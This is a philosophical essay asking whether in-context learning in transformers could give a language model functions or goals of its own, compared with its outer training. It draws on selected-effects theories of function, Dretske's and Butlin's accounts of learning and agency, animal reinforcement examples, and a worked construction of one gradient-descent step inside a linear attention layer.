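# In-context learning as a nested selection process that could ground goals

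## Why a selection history is used to say what a system aims at

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to change its behaviour in response to material in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user who puts a few solved problems into a large language model's prompt often gets better answers to the next problem of that kind. This ability bears on an older question in the philosophy of biology and mind about what makes it true that a system aims at one thing and not another. A common answer appeals to the system's past. A network that adapts within a single conversation has, in a sense, two pasts, its long training and the few pages of text it has just processed. It is an open question whether the short past can help determine what the network aims at in the way the long one does.

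### The triviality objection

A system's target is the outcome against which its behaviour counts as success or failure. The triviality objection is that merely saying a system optimizes something is uninformative, because anyone who has already watched a behaviour can name an outcome that it optimizes, whatever the behaviour is. For example, an observer can describe a stone rolling down a hill as minimizing its height, and this fits the whole descent. If the stone lodges against a tree halfway down, the observer can change the target to "reach that tree", and the description fits perfectly again.

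Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out from a system's behaviour which reward it is maximizing, but more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a behaviour is optimal for R if no other behaviour collects a larger expected total. If R is zero everywhere, every behaviour collects zero, so all of them are optimal. A less degenerate R gives 1 for each step that matches the record of what the system did and 0 for any other step, which makes the recorded behaviour the best one possible.

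In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from cases like these. They use a definition of agency with four conditions: a system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in light of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior choice. Someone has to decide whether a stick in a person's hand is part of the person, which variables go into the causal model, and which changes in output count as adaptation. Someone also has to decide what counts as a goal, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement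 of agency holds only relative to one. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

The zero reward seems to show that a judgement about goals needs some further principle. Abel and colleagues also claim that the choice of principle is arbitrary, but their case for this is weaker. The principles they list (simplicity, maximum entropy, and Daniel Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful) all take the behaviour as given and rank ways of describing it, so they leave the observer a lot of freedom in choosing a description. A principle that also used some other fact about the system might leave less.

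Measuring behaviour more carefully does not obviously help to establish what a system aims at. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behaviour. Their example is a "cheese-craving stone" in a maze where a mouse would look for cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behaviour and its best possible behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MacDermott and colleagues may have an answer, since on the measure a system is never directed at something it cannot affect. A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit different targets, as when a record of play fits both winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

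### Selected effects

Selected effects theorists take the missing fact from history. They hold that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) uses zebra stripes as its stock example. Biologists' leading hypothesis is that biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. If that is right, striped zebras once left more offspring than plain ones because the stripes kept flies off, and this partly explains why zebras have stripes today. Stripes also entertain guests on safari, but zebras don't have stripes for that reason, so entertaining guests is a side effect rather than a function.

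The example illustrates most of what theorists want from an account of function. Defining functions by selection history distinguishes them from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses. It also removes the apparent paradox of stripes being caused by their own effects, because the effects of earlier stripes explain the presence of later ones. And it allows for malfunction. Because a trait's function depends on its past rather than its present state, a broken arm keeps a function that it cannot perform. In a later paper (2024), Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, and stresses that such facts do not depend on anyone's interests or research agenda, which directly answers the charge of arbitrariness.

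No earlier stones lasted or multiplied because they rolled downhill, so "getting low" doesn't explain why the stone is there or why it rolls. An observer may still say the stone has a target, but nothing in its history supports this. By contrast, people made and kept thermostats because they follow the dial, so a thermostat that always gives 20° is broken, however well "set the room to 20°" describes it. Selected effects theorists usually apply their theory to organisms rather than artifacts, but the reasoning has the same form. A drawback of the theory is that a thing without a past has no functions, even if it is a perfect copy of one that has them, as in the Swampman thought experiment.

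The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Larry Wright's early formula for functions: the function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip is there because it conducts electricity, so by the formula conducting electricity is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such results by replacing the loose "because" with a history of selection. Others hold the rival systemic theory, on which a part's function is its contribution to whatever activity of the whole is under analysis. Functions then again depend on the observer's choice, and the theory does not by itself account for malfunction.

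A selection history does not always single out one target. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters means down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up to their deaths. Fred Dretske asked whether this is a mistake. It is if the magnets' function is to point to oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to point to magnetic north. Past selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. So a smaller version of the problem of grain remains, because history rules out safari guests but does not decide between a few closely related targets.

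### Selection without copying, and the rocks on the beach

Traditional selected effects theorists hold that a trait must be copied to have a function, as stripes are when zebras have striped offspring. Garson thinks this requirement has no principled basis, and his main evidence comes from the brain. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the following months most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they continued to do so after the deprived eye could see again. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. The synapses from the working eye must have displaced those from the deprived eye. Synapses have no offspring, but the surviving ones survived because they carried visual information, and we can tell when they fail to carry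 it. Any reason to say that stripes have a function is also a reason to say that these synapses do.

Under Garson's generalized selected effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or merely last longer, than its rivals in a population. Garson applies the theory to trial-and-error learning too, but not to every change in the brain. Under Hebb's rule, for example, two neurons that are often active together become more likely to be active together again. If nothing loses out in the process, he sees no selection and no new function.

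On a beach, soft rocks erode and hard ones remain because they are hard. If outlasting others were enough to give a trait a function, withstanding the waves would be the function of the rocks' hardness. Yet nobody thinks that a hard rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson takes this objection seriously for reasons of method more than intuition. His theory is supposed to identify the process behind biologists' talk of functions, and biologists do not talk that way about rocks, clouds or hurricanes.

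Garson first replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. One rock's erosion makes no difference to the next. Neander answered with the example of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the surf, where the hard rocks wear down the soft ones. Garson then required that each member interact with many others, not just its neighbours. Peter Schulte responded with the example of a rockfall, and Brandon Conley with that of a rock tumbler, in which any rock can hit any other.

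In 2024 Garson gave up this wording and specified the kind of influence he meant. The members of a population must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects through shared resources, with each one's use changing the others' ability to use them. Two mice racing for one food pellet qualify. So do animals that help each other to a water hole, since cooperation counts as well as competition. Synapses on a single target cell presumably qualify too. Rocks in a tumbler do not, because they collide without using a shared resource.

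This condition excludes the rocks, though after so many rounds of revision it looks tailored to them. Garson defends it by arguing that whether individuals interact does not depend on an observer, unlike a population that someone marks off by drawing a line on a map. He also argues that requiring copying would not have spared the traditional theory a similar problem, because clay crystals can apparently undergo a sort of natural selection, with copying, and nobody ascribes functions to them.

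*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) excludes the beach in another way, without requiring a population. It requires that a system's features vary randomly over time, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the persistence of each state resembles that of the states just before it. Weathering does not qualify because it only filters a fixed stock of rocks and generates no new variation. Arthur illustrates cumulative selection in a single system, which is never copied, with a combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels and a 23-letter target phrase. At one random guess a second, hitting the whole phrase at once takes about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, about ten minutes is enough, even when the letters have to come right in order (23 × 26 = 598 seconds).

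Arthur offers his conditions as a theory of adaptation, not of function. They are attractive here because a network adapting within one context looks more like the lock than like a herd of zebras. But they are broad enough that the reflectivity of a whole planet can meet them, so anyone who used them to assign functions would have to explain why that reflectivity cannot malfunction.

### Transformers and their two loops

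A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Outer training is the process that sets these weights before anyone uses the network. Developers choose a loss L, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and an algorithm then changes the weights w over and over by the rule

w → w − η∇L(w),

that is, by a small step of size η in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For a language model the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a huge stock of text. Developers of chatbots usually add a stage of training on human ratings of the answers.

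Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list at one position take in information from the lists at earlier positions. The network uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They depend on the context and do not outlast it, while the network's weights are the same for every context. If a model with fixed weights handles the tenth problem in a prompt better than the first, the improvement must therefore come from its activations.

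Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this kind of improvement widely known with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights. On a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% after one worked example and 71.2% after several, with no change to its weights. They described training as an outer loop, in which the model develops a broad set of skills, and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop that runs when the model processes a sequence. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses this description. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner loop can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, way of updating and biases.

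Brown and colleagues use the word "learning", but in a footnote they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. The broader term "in-context adaptation" covers both, since it means any change in behaviour that comes from the contents of the input or memory while the weights stay fixed.

Even the outer loop is not obviously a selection history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection that gives configurations of weights their functions, but grants that mutations are random while gradient descent pushes the weights towards lower loss. Arthur considers the same objection and thinks that admitting biased search does little harm, since animal breeding is biased too. Training is harder to count as selection on Garson's theory, because it ordinarily changes one network step by step, with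 no rivals for that network to outlast. This looks closer to Hebb's rule than to the kittens' synapses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), also question whether models undergo the right kind of selection, and reply that learning may be enough. They rely on Nicholas Shea's account of what can set standards of success. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea includes natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism, and learning from feedback. Because learning from feedback counts, it is fairly easy to argue that outer training sets a target. But anyone who accepts outer training on these grounds cannot reject the inner loop merely because nothing in it replicates or competes.

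### Two readings and four questions

On the own-history reading, in-context adaptation is itself a selection history and fixes a target. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) attributes a similar idea to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who suggest that language models may gain functions "on the fly" from examples in a prompt. On the mechanism reading, in-context adaptation only carries out a procedure whose target was already fixed by outer training.

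Defenders of the mechanism reading can borrow a distinction from Millikan. A mechanism has a direct function if selection favoured it for some effect. What the mechanism produces as a means to that effect has a derived function, even if nothing like it existed before. Natural selection favoured the brain's way of pruning synapses because it fits an animal to its circumstances, so a new arrangement of synapses has the derived function of fitting this particular animal to its particular circumstances. Garson accepts the distinction but thinks it is unnecessary for synapses, which in his view earn functions directly. Derived functions are harder to dismiss for transformers, because outer training produced whatever procedure runs in the inner loop. *From Frege to chatGPT* makes the related point that, when a network generalized to a problem in its context, the problem was familiar from the standpoint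 of the outer loop.

The two readings often have the same implications. If a prompt contains ten English sentences with French translations, an eleventh answer in German is an error on both readings. They differ on the source of the standard, and therefore on cases where the context and the training imply different standards.

On either reading, having a function is not enough to have a goal. A function is any standard set by history, so even stripes have one, whereas a goal belongs to an agent whose actions serve later outcomes. *Machine learning, functions and goals* makes a similar distinction between systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from reward, and systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from correct answers. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's value as a means, through its effect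 on later inputs. A model could thus acquire a function from its context without acquiring a goal from it.

Which reading fits depends on the details of a case, and four questions bring them out.

1. What varies? There have to be alternatives, whether they are actions tried one after another or candidate rules somewhere in the activations. A context that merely switches on a fixed response offers none.

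2. What persists, and because of which effect? A behaviour may become more frequent because it brought a reward, or because it resembles the text that came before. Only the reward is an effect of the behaviour.

3. Does that effect explain the present disposition? This is the test that the stripes pass. If the model would act the same way whatever its earlier actions had brought about, for instance because it recognised the task from training, then the history in the context explains nothing.

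4. Can the behaviour fail by a standard other than the outer training's? Garson allows such conflicts: the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned one of pursuing cocaine instead. But Millikan's derived functions can conflict with direct ones as well. "Pass the salt" has the direct function of getting someone to pass the salt, and a speaker who says it sarcastically gives it a derived function that runs against this. A second standard therefore favours the own-history reading only where the effects recorded in the context also explain why the behaviour is there.

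## Trial-and-error learning in animals

An animal that learns by trial and error has two selection histories, one inside the other. Evolution produced the parts of its brain that let it learn. During the animal's life, those parts make it repeat some behaviours and drop others, depending on their consequences. Behaviours that bring reward become more frequent, a regularity psychologists call the law of effect. The psychologist B. F. Skinner compared this kind of learning to natural selection, and Dennett (1974) argued that the law of effect and natural selection both attract philosophers because they explain things that look purposeful without assuming any purpose at the start.

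Animal learning is a good test of whether a short history of selection within a longer one can give behaviour a target of its own. If weeks of rewards cannot do this for an animal, a few pages of text are unlikely to do it for a network.

### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only a system that has learned can act in this sense. Patrick Butlin explains the theory in *Machine learning, functions and goals* with the example of a bird. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some of the pellets and eat them. They taste good, so a connection forms in its brain between the visual state and pecking, and the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively.

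The theory sets three conditions for an output of some type B (here, pecking and eating) to be an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment, as the bird's visual state correlates with red pellets.

2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.

3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

The third condition matters most. If the bird's visual state came on at random, pecking in that state would bring a tasty pellet no more often than pecking at any other time, and the connection would probably never form. So the state's correlation with red pellets is part of why it now produces pecking. Dretske concludes that the state has become an indicator of red pellets and represents them. It can also misrepresent, for instance when a red bead triggers it.

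*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger have that effect. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but only because an electrician once wired the button to the bell. Similarly, the sight of a pellet triggers the bird's peck, and the earlier pecks and their rewards are the structuring cause because they made the sight have this effect.

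Dretske uses this distinction to give reasons a role in explaining behaviour. A neuroscientist can describe how today's visual state produces today's peck without mentioning what the state represents. But to explain how the connection formed, the neuroscientist has to mention the state's correlation with red pellets, which also gives the state its content. The problem of grain returns here. If every red thing the bird ever pecked at was a pellet, its rewards fit "red thing" as well as "red pellet", so it is unclear which content structured the connection.

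### Why learning and not evolution

The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state must correlate with the season and cause the change, and evolution presumably set this up because the change helped the plant's ancestors. Dretske denies that the plant acts, though its case looks a lot like the bird's.

His reason is that natural selection can explain why the gilias alive today are of a kind that changes colour, since plants of other kinds left fewer offspring, but this particular gilia changes colour because of the genes it inherited and the way it grew. It would be wired the same way even if its internal state had never matched the season during its life. The bird would be wired differently without the correlation in its own past, because that correlation changed its brain. So what an internal state indicates helps explain why this individual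 bird pecks, but not why this individual plant changes colour.

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, criticised this part of the theory. *Machine learning, functions and goals* reports his objection that it is not clear why learning has to set up the match between environment, internal state and behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so instead. A second bird might, for example, hatch with exactly the connection that the first one acquired. It would peck at the same pellets and make the same mistakes about red beads. If talk of content helps explain what the first bird does, it seems just as useful for the second.

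One reply to Dennett is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it only restates the verdict that Dennett wants a reason for. Butlin suggests that a textbook notion of autonomy might help, on which an agent must be partly independent of the knowledge its designers built in. He then grants Dretske the point and turns to a different problem. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) gives a similar reason, that agency presupposes control and systems acquire control by learning. A defender of Dennett can answer that some control seems to be inborn, as when a foal stands up within hours of birth. Dretske's restriction is easier to defend as a claim about what explains an individual's behaviour than as a claim about which things are agents.

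In 1990 Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry made a related complaint, introducing the term "phylogeny fallacy" for using a population's evolution to explain an individual's development. Someone who says that a behaviour is innate because selection favoured it has not described how the behaviour develops in a growing animal. Zing-Yang Kuo had made much the same point in 1921, when he wrote that when we call a behaviour an instinct, we only admit that we do not know how it developed.

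*The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) brings this charge against philosophers who explain mental content by selected effects. They hold that a norm belongs to a type of trait, because natural selection acts on types. But mistakes happen in individual animals. If one rat misjudges a distance and its sister does not, their shared evolutionary history cannot explain the difference. Rama includes Dretske because Dretske classifies some behaviour as genetically programmed and some as learned. Dretske did add that the two are intertwined, but Rama thinks this still mixes evolutionary causes into an account of development.

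The charge seems right about explanations of behaviour but less convincing about norms. A selected effects theorist who says that a malformed heart is supposed to pump blood is identifying the standard it falls short of, not explaining how it grew or what deformed it. That standard can come from the history of a type even when the defect has a purely developmental cause. When it comes to explaining behaviour, though, the charge supports Dretske's reliance on learning, because a history of reward happened to the same animal whose behaviour we want to explain. Rama also demands that a theory identify the intrinsic properties that make a system intentional. Neither kind of history can meet this demand alone, since a perfect replica of the bird would share all its intrinsic properties and none of its past.

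### A rat that works for saccharin

On Millikan's account of derived functions, learned behaviour can have a function without reward being a second source of standards. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, gives the example of an imaginary chameleon that turns a colour pattern no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has the derived function of hiding the animal, because selection favoured the pigment mechanism in the skin for doing that. A learned behaviour could get a function in the same way. In a passage that Rama quotes, Millikan writes that for learned abilities, natural selection selected for "the ability to learn in a certain way".

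On both accounts, a bird that learns to eat nourishing pellets succeeds when it eats them. The accounts differ over a rat in a box with a lever that delivers drops of saccharin solution. Saccharin tastes sweet but gives the body no energy, yet rats will work for it. At first the rat sniffs, rears and scratches, and one of these movements happens to push the lever down. Over many trials, the rat presses the lever more often and makes the other movements less. Suppose the apparatus works perfectly, so the rat gets saccharin every time it presses.

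If reward gives the behaviour its function directly, the function of pressing is to bring a sweet taste, because that taste made the rat press again after earlier presses. Every press then succeeds. Suppose instead that pressing has only a derived function. A liking for sweetness presumably helped the rat's ancestors because sweet foods contained sugar. If the function of the learning mechanism is to strengthen behaviours that bring nourishment, the derived function of pressing is to bring nourishment, and every press fails because saccharin provides none. If an experimenter replaces the saccharin with a nourishing but tasteless liquid, pressing fulfils the derived function but not the direct one.

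A defender of derived functions can reduce the conflict. The learning mechanism gets energy for the animal by repeating whatever brought a sweet taste, and both steps may be among its functions. A press that delivers saccharin then succeeds at bringing a sweet taste but fails at getting energy, much like the magnets in Dretske's bacteria, which can succeed at a nearer function and fail at a further one. The two accounts still differ on why sweetness counts: on the derived account because it once led to sugar, and on the direct account because it kept this rat pressing. Suppose a mutation makes some useless chemical delicious to one rat, which then learns to press for it. The direct account gives the pressing a function that the chemical satisfies, while the derived account does not, unless the function of the learning mechanism is so broad that anything rewarding will do.

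The rat's behavior supports the own-history reading on the questions that separate it from the mechanism reading. The rat tried alternatives, and pressing was selected because of its effect. That effect still explains the disposition, since a rat whose lever stops delivering anything will eventually stop pressing. A press can also succeed by the standard of reward while failing by the standard of evolution. This makes a strong case for the own-history reading but does not refute the mechanism reading, because a press could have both a direct and a derived function.

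Drug addiction, Garson's own example of a learned function in conflict with an evolved one, resembles the rat's case. Addictive drugs cause midbrain neurons to release dopamine, sometimes much more than food or sex does, and the dopamine reinforces whatever the person did to get the drug. Other pleasures fade, and drug-seeking displaces other behaviour. Through this reinforcement, the habit can acquire different functions in different people. If someone kept taking a drug because it relieved their social anxiety, then relieving anxiety is a function of the habit, and Garson thinks knowing this would help in designing treatment.

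He adds that in every case one function of drug-taking is to release dopamine, because that is how the behaviour gets reinforced. By the same reasoning, releasing dopamine is a function of the rat's lever pressing, and it may also be a function of most behaviours that animals learn through reward. So the direct account has its own problem with picking out a single target. It rules out nourishment as the target of pressing for saccharin, but the target could still be any step in the chain from the drop of liquid to the taste to the dopamine.

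### Whether learning has to copy anything

Millikan's theory allows learned behaviour to have direct functions, even though it requires copying. As Garson notes, she treats learned behaviours such as handshakes as products of selection, in which reward causes some behaviours to recur more than others. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) describes her test for copying. Roughly, B is a copy of A if B resembles A in some respect because A was that way, so that if A had been different, B would have been too. Lever presses seem to pass this test, since a rat whose first rewarded presses had been with its left paw would probably have gone on using its left paw. The own-history reading of the rat therefore does not depend on Garson's more permissive theory.

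That theory matters more for changes inside the brain. Garson uses an example from the biologist J. Z. Young, in which an octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs. One synapse links this neuron to a neuron that causes attack, and another links it to a neuron that causes retreat. The synapses start out equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat. It attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain triggers a mechanism that inhibits the attack synapse. The next time a crab appears, the octopus will probably retreat. Garson holds that the function of the surviving synapse is to cause retreat from crabs, even though that synapse was never copied.

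The example does not quite fit selected effects theories, which depend on what a trait did in the past. At this point in the story, the retreat synapse has never caused a retreat. It survived because its rival had bad effects, which is not enough to show that selection favoured it for its own effects. A longer story, in which the octopus sometimes retreats and comes to no harm, would fit the theory better.

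Garson prefers direct functions to derived ones partly for parsimony, since selection alone can then explain functions in evolution and in the brain. He also argues that derived functions can be hard to identify. In people who read English, a patch of the brain called the visual word form area responds to strings of letters that follow English spelling rules. Neuroscientists tend to think that its function is to recognise written words, though writing is too recent for natural selection to have given it that function. To derive the function from an evolved mechanism, we'd first have to know which mechanism built the patch, and whether that mechanism's function was to recognise shapes, aid communication or track correlations. This difficulty is a good reason for neuroscientists not to rely on derived functions, but it doesn't show that the patch lacks one.

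Francis Crick objected that almost any theory of the brain could be called a theory of synaptic selection, because in every theory some synapses grow stronger while others weaken. If all these changes conferred functions, even an epileptic seizure might have one. Garson replies that members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, the same condition he uses against the rocks. Some evidence suggests that synapses in the visual cortex do this by competing for a growth factor that the target cell produces. When experimenters supplied extra growth factor, the usual separate columns for the two eyes did not form, as one would expect if the competition had ended. When they removed the growth factor, the inputs from both eyes decayed.

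Garson admits that nobody knows how common selection is in the brain compared with growth without competition. But he thinks reward gives a behaviour a function if it reinforces that behaviour over others, even if none of the synaptic changes behind it are selective. The same would apply to a network, since its outputs could compete for reward even if its activations showed nothing like competition.

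Roloff defends the requirement of copying. One of his objections is that Garson cannot explain why only the octopus's two synapses are competing. The synapses last only as long as the octopus does, and its survival depends on other octopuses that want the same food, so those octopuses seem to belong to the population too. Garson's later condition about shared resources partly answers this, since an octopus is not a synapse and another octopus's synapses do not draw on the same target cell.

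Another objection is that persistence explains less than copying. Copying can explain how a trait spread and why an individual has this trait rather than another. Outlasting rivals explains only why a particular thing is still around with nearly all its properties. This objection seems to hold for rocks, but less so for synapses. Reward changes a synapse's strength while leaving many of its other properties alone, so we can ask why it has that particular strength, and the answer involves an effect. Roloff would give the strengthened connection a derived function, inherited from an evolved mechanism for strengthening whatever led to successful behaviour. He allows that persistence may also confer functions, but considers such cases marginal.

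Nicholas Shea's theory requires neither copying nor a population of rivals. Larry Wright's formula wrongly covers cases such as the man's grip on the electric pole. Shea lists particular processes that confer functions, rather than looking for one general condition that excludes such cases. As *Machine learning, functions and goals* explains, learning from feedback is on the list because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using representations. On this view, the rat's pressing has a function because feedback stabilised it, regardless of how the synapses changed.

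A list gives little guidance about unfamiliar cases, so anyone who wants to apply Shea's theory to in-context adaptation first has to decide whether such adaptation is learning from feedback. Butlin adds in support that all real forms of learning are products of evolution or design and so have functions, which should make us more confident that standards apply to what they produce. But this would be equally true if learned behaviours derived all their functions from the learning mechanisms, so it does not favour the own-history reading over the mechanism reading.

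### From functions to goals

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample in *Machine learning, functions and goals* is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network gave a probability to every category, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make the correct label more likely. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network correlated with pandas and produced the output "panda", and training had preserved the link between the pattern and the output because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action. It seems to have the function of classifying images, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

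Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen, chose joystick movements, and got the change in the score as its reward. The reward reflected how well it had done, but not which movement would have been correct. DQN's movements also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture had no effect on the next. To play well, DQN therefore had to learn to make moves that brought no immediate reward but led to situations where it could score.

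It did so by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Since nobody gives the system the true value of Q, it corrects its estimates by the temporal difference error:

δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The first two terms give an updated estimate of how good the action was, and the last term is the old estimate. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, so the system raises Q(s, a).

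Suppose that in situation s₁ the system can take 1 point and end the round, or move to s₂ for no points. In s₂ it can take 10 points and end the round. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. The first time the system takes the 10 points, the error is 10 and its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it moves from s₁ to s₂, it earns nothing, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the move rises to 2.25, which is already more than the 1 point available in s₁. With practice, the estimates approach 10 for taking the points in s₂ and 9 for moving there. The system then prefers the move, which earns nothing itself, because it leads to the 10 points.

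In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Being sensitive to instrumental value means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting some kind of feedback over whole episodes. Q-learning meets this condition by passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions. Other methods meet it by learning what each action leads to and searching forward through the possible consequences. Butlin argues that systems using these other methods are even capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons.

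Learning from reward is not sufficient for agency. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options that give random rewards, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and must learn which option is best. Its choices do not affect the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents, because there are no later inputs for them to exploit.

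On this account, if the bird could learn only that pecking at red things tastes good, it would resemble a bandit system, and its pecking would have a function without showing that it had a goal. The rat is a better candidate if it has to leave the lever and walk to a spout to drink. Pressing the lever brings no immediate reward, and the rat keeps doing it because it makes the walk to the spout worthwhile. Butlin leaves applying his account to animals for later work. He also says that it isn't meant to capture having a goal in mind, or psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

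Evolution made sweetness rewarding to the rat, and engineers chose the score as DQN's reward. The learner's goal can still differ from what the outer process selected for. Evolution presumably favoured the taste for sweetness because it led to sugar, but the rat's learning kept the presses that led to sweetness. By Butlin's standard, the rat's goal would then be something like sweetness, even though its brain evolved to find food.

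In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin describes what natural selection and learning have in common when they give rise to norms. In both, an entity has features that can persist or change, and an environment supplies it with inputs. The entity's outputs affect the environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features persist. Butlin attributes functions to the features, such as a combination of weights that survived training because of its effects, but attributes goals to the whole system. This is because only the whole system interacts with its environment over an episode, and we explain its outputs by their contribution to reward over that episode.

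Because past learning is what makes outputs into actions, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. It remains an agent after engineers stop its training and fix its weights. A network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move is not an agent on this view. DQN makes those moves because of their value as means to later reward, but that value influenced the copy only through the source of its training data. Butlin also accepts that a chance replica of a human being would not be an agent at first.

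Butlin objects to the view that reasoning in the moment is enough for action, whatever the system's past. He argues that this view would fail to separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His objection is weaker for systems that do reason at length. He also concedes that his own view seems to require a fairly long history, which he calls potentially troubling. But his description of how norms arise sets no minimum length, and the features that persist need not be weights. He also mentions behavioural dispositions, which a network can gain and lose within a single context if outer training has taught it to adapt to reward.

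## Transformers that fit a regression inside the forward pass

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a context, so it can't learn from the context by changing its connections, as the rat does. It might learn through its activations instead. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one slightly simplified attention layer can perform the same arithmetic on examples in the context as a step of gradient descent, the algorithm behind outer training. The layer does this in a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. If larger transformers do something similar, a learning process runs inside them after their own training has ended, and it is a natural candidate for the second selection history that the own-history reading needs.

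### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose the context contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, followed by a query x whose output is missing. Linear regression assumes that y = wx and looks for the w that fits the examples best. This w belongs to the regression and isn't one of the transformer's own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues measure the fit by half the mean squared error:

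L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ,

so each example contributes its error multiplied by its input.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2. At w = 0 both predictions are 0, so the errors are −2 and −4. The slope of the loss is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so the first step raises w by 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the prediction for the query becomes 3. At w = 1 the errors are −1 and −2 and the slope is −2.5, so the next step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each step halves the distance between w and 2, so the prediction approaches 6.

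An attention layer can do this without computing w. The layer multiplies each token by weight matrices to get its key, query and value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token in the context, then sums the values, weighted by these products. Before summing, standard transformers apply softmax, a function that makes the products positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step, which is the only change to the layer that the construction needs.

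In the construction, each example is a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token is (x, −w₀x), where w₀ is the starting value of w. The layer's weights make the key xᵢ, the query x and the value w₀xᵢ − yᵢ, which is the example's error. They also multiply the sum by η/N. The layer therefore adds

(η/N) Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢx

to the second entry of the query token, and this equals −Δw·x. In the example, the query token starts as (3, 0). The products of key and query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the layer adds 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3. A final sign change gives 3, the same prediction as before.

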